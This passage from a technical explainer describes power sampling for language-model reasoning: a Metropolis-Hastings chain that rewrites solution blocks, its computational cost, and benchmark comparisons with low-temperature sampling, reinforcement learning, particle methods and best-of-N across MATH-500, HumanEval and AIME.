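Sampling at low temperature favours a first word that leads to many mediocre solutions, while the power distribution favours a first word that leads to a single good solution. Karan and Du (2025) give a similar example in *Reasoning with Sampling* and argue that the difference matters for reasoning because a few early tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds.

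### A Markov chain over solutions

To sample from the power distribution directly, a program would have to add up p^a over every possible text. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm doesn't need that sum, and Karan and Du apply it as follows:

1. The program extends the solution by a block of 192 tokens, using the model at a temperature of 1/4.
2. It picks a position at random anywhere in the solution so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
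3. It accepts or rejects the rewritten version.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then returns to step 1 for the next block, until the solution is finished.

The probability of acceptance in step 3 is the following ratio, or 1 if the ratio is larger:

p(new)⁴ × q(old ending) / (p(old)⁴ × q(new ending))

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that ending from the chosen position. If the new version is 0.8 times as probable as the old one, and the rewriting step was equally likely to produce either, the program accepts it with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41.

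Working block by block gives the chain a reasonable starting point at each stage. A chain that started from a random full solution might take an enormous number of steps to reach good ones.

The method needs no training, no set of example problems and no way to check answers, but it discards many of the tokens it generates. With N steps per block, a block length of B and a final length of T tokens, it generates about N × T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For Karan and Du's average solution of 679 tokens, this is 10 × 679/768, or 8.8 times. For a solution of 3,072 tokens, the longest they allowed, it is 40 times.

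### What the chain adds to a lower temperature

Karan and Du compared power sampling with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature of 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
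| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on maths and science and did better on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. However, most of its improvement over ordinary sampling comes from the lower temperature, which takes no extra computation. On MATH-500, the Markov chain accounts for only 5.8 points of the 25.2-point improvement.

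The largest reported advantage of sampling over reinforcement learning was about 60 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval. The gap was this large partly because training on maths problems had lowered the model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score from 21.3% to 58.5%.

Power sampling also kept more variety than reinforcement learning. Karan and Du counted a MATH-500 problem as solved if any attempt was right, and the model trained with reinforcement learning had an advantage only when each problem got a single attempt.

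Later reruns found a somewhat smaller gain. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the method eight times with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged 72.1% on MATH-500, below the published 74.8%. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (a different paper with the same main title), Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) got 73.1% with the Markov chain and 68.3% with low-temperature sampling.

### How many steps the chain needs

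Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH-500 stopped improving at about ten Markov chain steps per block, which is very few for a chain over texts of hundreds of tokens. The first two steps added 3 to 4 percentage points, and the next eight added at most another 3 to 4. Zhou and colleagues also saw only minor gains beyond ten steps.

A plateau in accuracy doesn't prove that the chain has reached its target. The chain for the lost phone would also have looked stable after a hundred steps at home. Suppose the choice at token 20 decides the solution. When only 192 tokens have been written, each random rewrite has a 10% chance of starting early enough to change that choice, but the program can't yet compare the complete solutions it leads to. By 768 tokens, the chance has fallen to 2.6% per rewrite.

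Zhou and colleagues therefore compute the entropy at each token, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next, and rewrite mostly from positions where entropy suddenly rises. To check that these positions matter, they had the model rewrite MATH-500 solutions 16 times from various positions. The share of different final answers among the rewrites was 63% when the position followed a large rise in entropy and 47% when it didn't.

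They also proved a result about mixing time for an idealised tree of solutions, in which all complete solutions are about equally probable and entropy rises exactly at the branches. Their chain needs a number of steps proportional to the number of decisions, while a chain that picks positions uniformly needs at least on the order of the total length divided by the position of the first decision. For a 1,000-token solution with five decisions, the first at token 10, this is on the order of five steps against at least 100, ignoring constants. The proof covers a chain that works on the whole solution at once, not block by block, and real solutions don't fit its assumptions exactly.

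The new rule raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 73.1% to 79.0%. Qwen3-8B-Base gained only 0.7 points on the same problems, which was not statistically significant.

Guo and colleagues found that more steps did help in a version of their method where each rewrite stays within the current block. With one proposed rewrite per step, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.6% with ten steps to 75.1% with 50. The plateau at ten steps therefore isn't a general rule. Smaller changes may need more steps to have the same effect.

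### Cheaper and parallel methods

Guo and colleagues save computation by not rewriting blocks in which the model's uncertainty was never very high. In the other blocks, they concentrate on the places where uncertainty was high and consider five rewrites at each step. Over eight runs on MATH-500, the version that rewrites only within the current block took a quarter to a third as long as Karan and Du's method and was 0.9 to 1.7 points more accurate at the recommended settings. On HumanEval, it was nine to ten times faster, with no clear change in accuracy.

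The method omits part of the correction that would make the long-run distribution exact. The version that can also rewrite earlier blocks was more accurate than Karan and Du's chain and produced solutions with noticeably higher probabilities. A better score is therefore not evidence that a program samples more faithfully from the power distribution.

Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, replace the single chain with many partial solutions extended in parallel. The program gives each one an importance weight. When the weights become too uneven, it copies partial solutions with large weights and drops those with small ones. The method suits hardware that can extend many texts at once.

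In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a particle method with 64 partial solutions scored 78.9% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with about the same accuracy and running time as their own Markov chain. Guo and colleagues quote 74.2% for the published version of the particle method, so implementation details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. A variant that generates possible continuations to estimate how good each partial solution will turn out took nearly twice as long and wasn't consistently better.

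A simpler alternative is best-of-N, which draws several independent solutions and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the same number of tokens as their chain, it scored 75.7% on MATH-500 with ordinary samples, compared with 78.8% for the chain. This suggests that the chain's advantage doesn't come only from extra computation. But the comparison didn't include a majority vote, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites other work in which best-of-N recovered most of power sampling's gains.

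### Little or no gain on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues applied Karan and Du's method to three other models. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling. These gains look much smaller than the original gains partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.

The harder test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 30 problems from each year. The table shows the share of correct answers. The first column gives results for the model when it always took the most probable next token.

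| Model and year | Most probable token | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so most differences between the first three columns are small. Power sampling showed no consistent benefit and scored well below reinforcement learning every time. Zhou and colleagues got higher scores with power sampling than with a low temperature on the 2026 examination, but the gains could have been due to chance for the two models they tested for significance.

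The method also increased the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Once a text has started to repeat itself, each further repetition can be highly probable, so raising probabilities to the fourth power favours texts that keep repeating.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

Repeated sampling can give a wrong answer because there were too few samples, because the sampler was inaccurate, or because the learned distribution favours the wrong answer. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

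A plain majority vote uses exact samples from the model's distribution, so its errors can come only from having too few samples or from the learned distribution. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested majority votes over 16 samples with three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among those samples could have helped in the other 57%.

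An answer with a probability of 0.05 is missing from 16 samples 44% of the time, so an answer that never appeared may still have a nonzero probability. Drawing more samples would eventually produce it, but a more common answer would still win the vote. More samples can correct the vote only if the right answer is the model's most probable one.

For power sampling, even a perfect sampler can do harm. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, let P be the probability that an exact draw from the power distribution is right, and proved that as a increases, P changes at the rate

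P × (1 − P) × (average log p of right texts − average log p of wrong texts)

with both averages taken under the current power distribution. More sharpening helps only as long as right solutions have the higher average. To see why, note that the odds of a right answer are the sum of p^a over right texts divided by the same sum over wrong texts. The logarithm of each sum grows at a rate equal to the average of log p over the texts in it, so the log odds change at a rate equal to the difference between the two averages.

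In the example where the right answer has probability 0.35 and the wrong ones have 0.45 and 0.20, P is 35% for a = 1, 34% for a = 2, 26% for a = 4 and 12% for a = 8. Mild sharpening lowers P only slightly because it also suppresses the less likely wrong answer.

The best amount of sharpening varied between problems. Among 20 problems from MATH-500, Xiao and colleagues found one that did best with a = 16 and others that did best with a moderate value. Using a = 4 for every problem gave an accuracy 17 points lower than the best tested value for each would have. They propose adjusting a for each problem, using agreement among sampled answers as a substitute for knowing which are right. This should work less well where agreement is misleading, as it often was for the models in Bahuguna's experiment.

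The evidence bears on the three causes as follows:

| Cause of failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | More samples, with a rule for stopping early | Gains from three samples in Loo's tests; savings from stopping rules |
| Inaccurate sampler | More steps, or better places to rewrite | Zhou and colleagues' choice of positions; Guo and colleagues' 50-step chain |
| Wrong learned distribution | More training, or information from outside the model | Votes that lower accuracy in Bahuguna's study; concentrated errors in Althoubi's; missing right answers in Ma and Zhang's; Xiao and colleagues' theorem |

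Either of the last two causes could explain the failure on AIME. Zhang and colleagues allowed solutions of up to 8,192 tokens and divided them into 16 blocks, so each block had 512 tokens instead of 192, but they kept ten steps per block. Karan and Du had warned that longer blocks need more steps. But the extra repetition suggests that the most probable texts were often bad. Running much longer chains on the same problems would help show which cause matters more.

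Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues points towards the learned distribution. They had Qwen3-4B write solutions, but used the token chosen by a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90% of the benefit of reinforcement learning on AIME. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" was enough to raise its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

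Information from outside the model can also correct a vote. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs for the same problem and changed the vote if at least six programs gave the same answer and it differed from the vote. This corrected 2.6% of all votes and spoiled none. Applying the same rule to eight further solutions from the same model changed almost nothing. A more accurate second model could correct more errors, but using that model alone worked at least as well, even with half as many samples.
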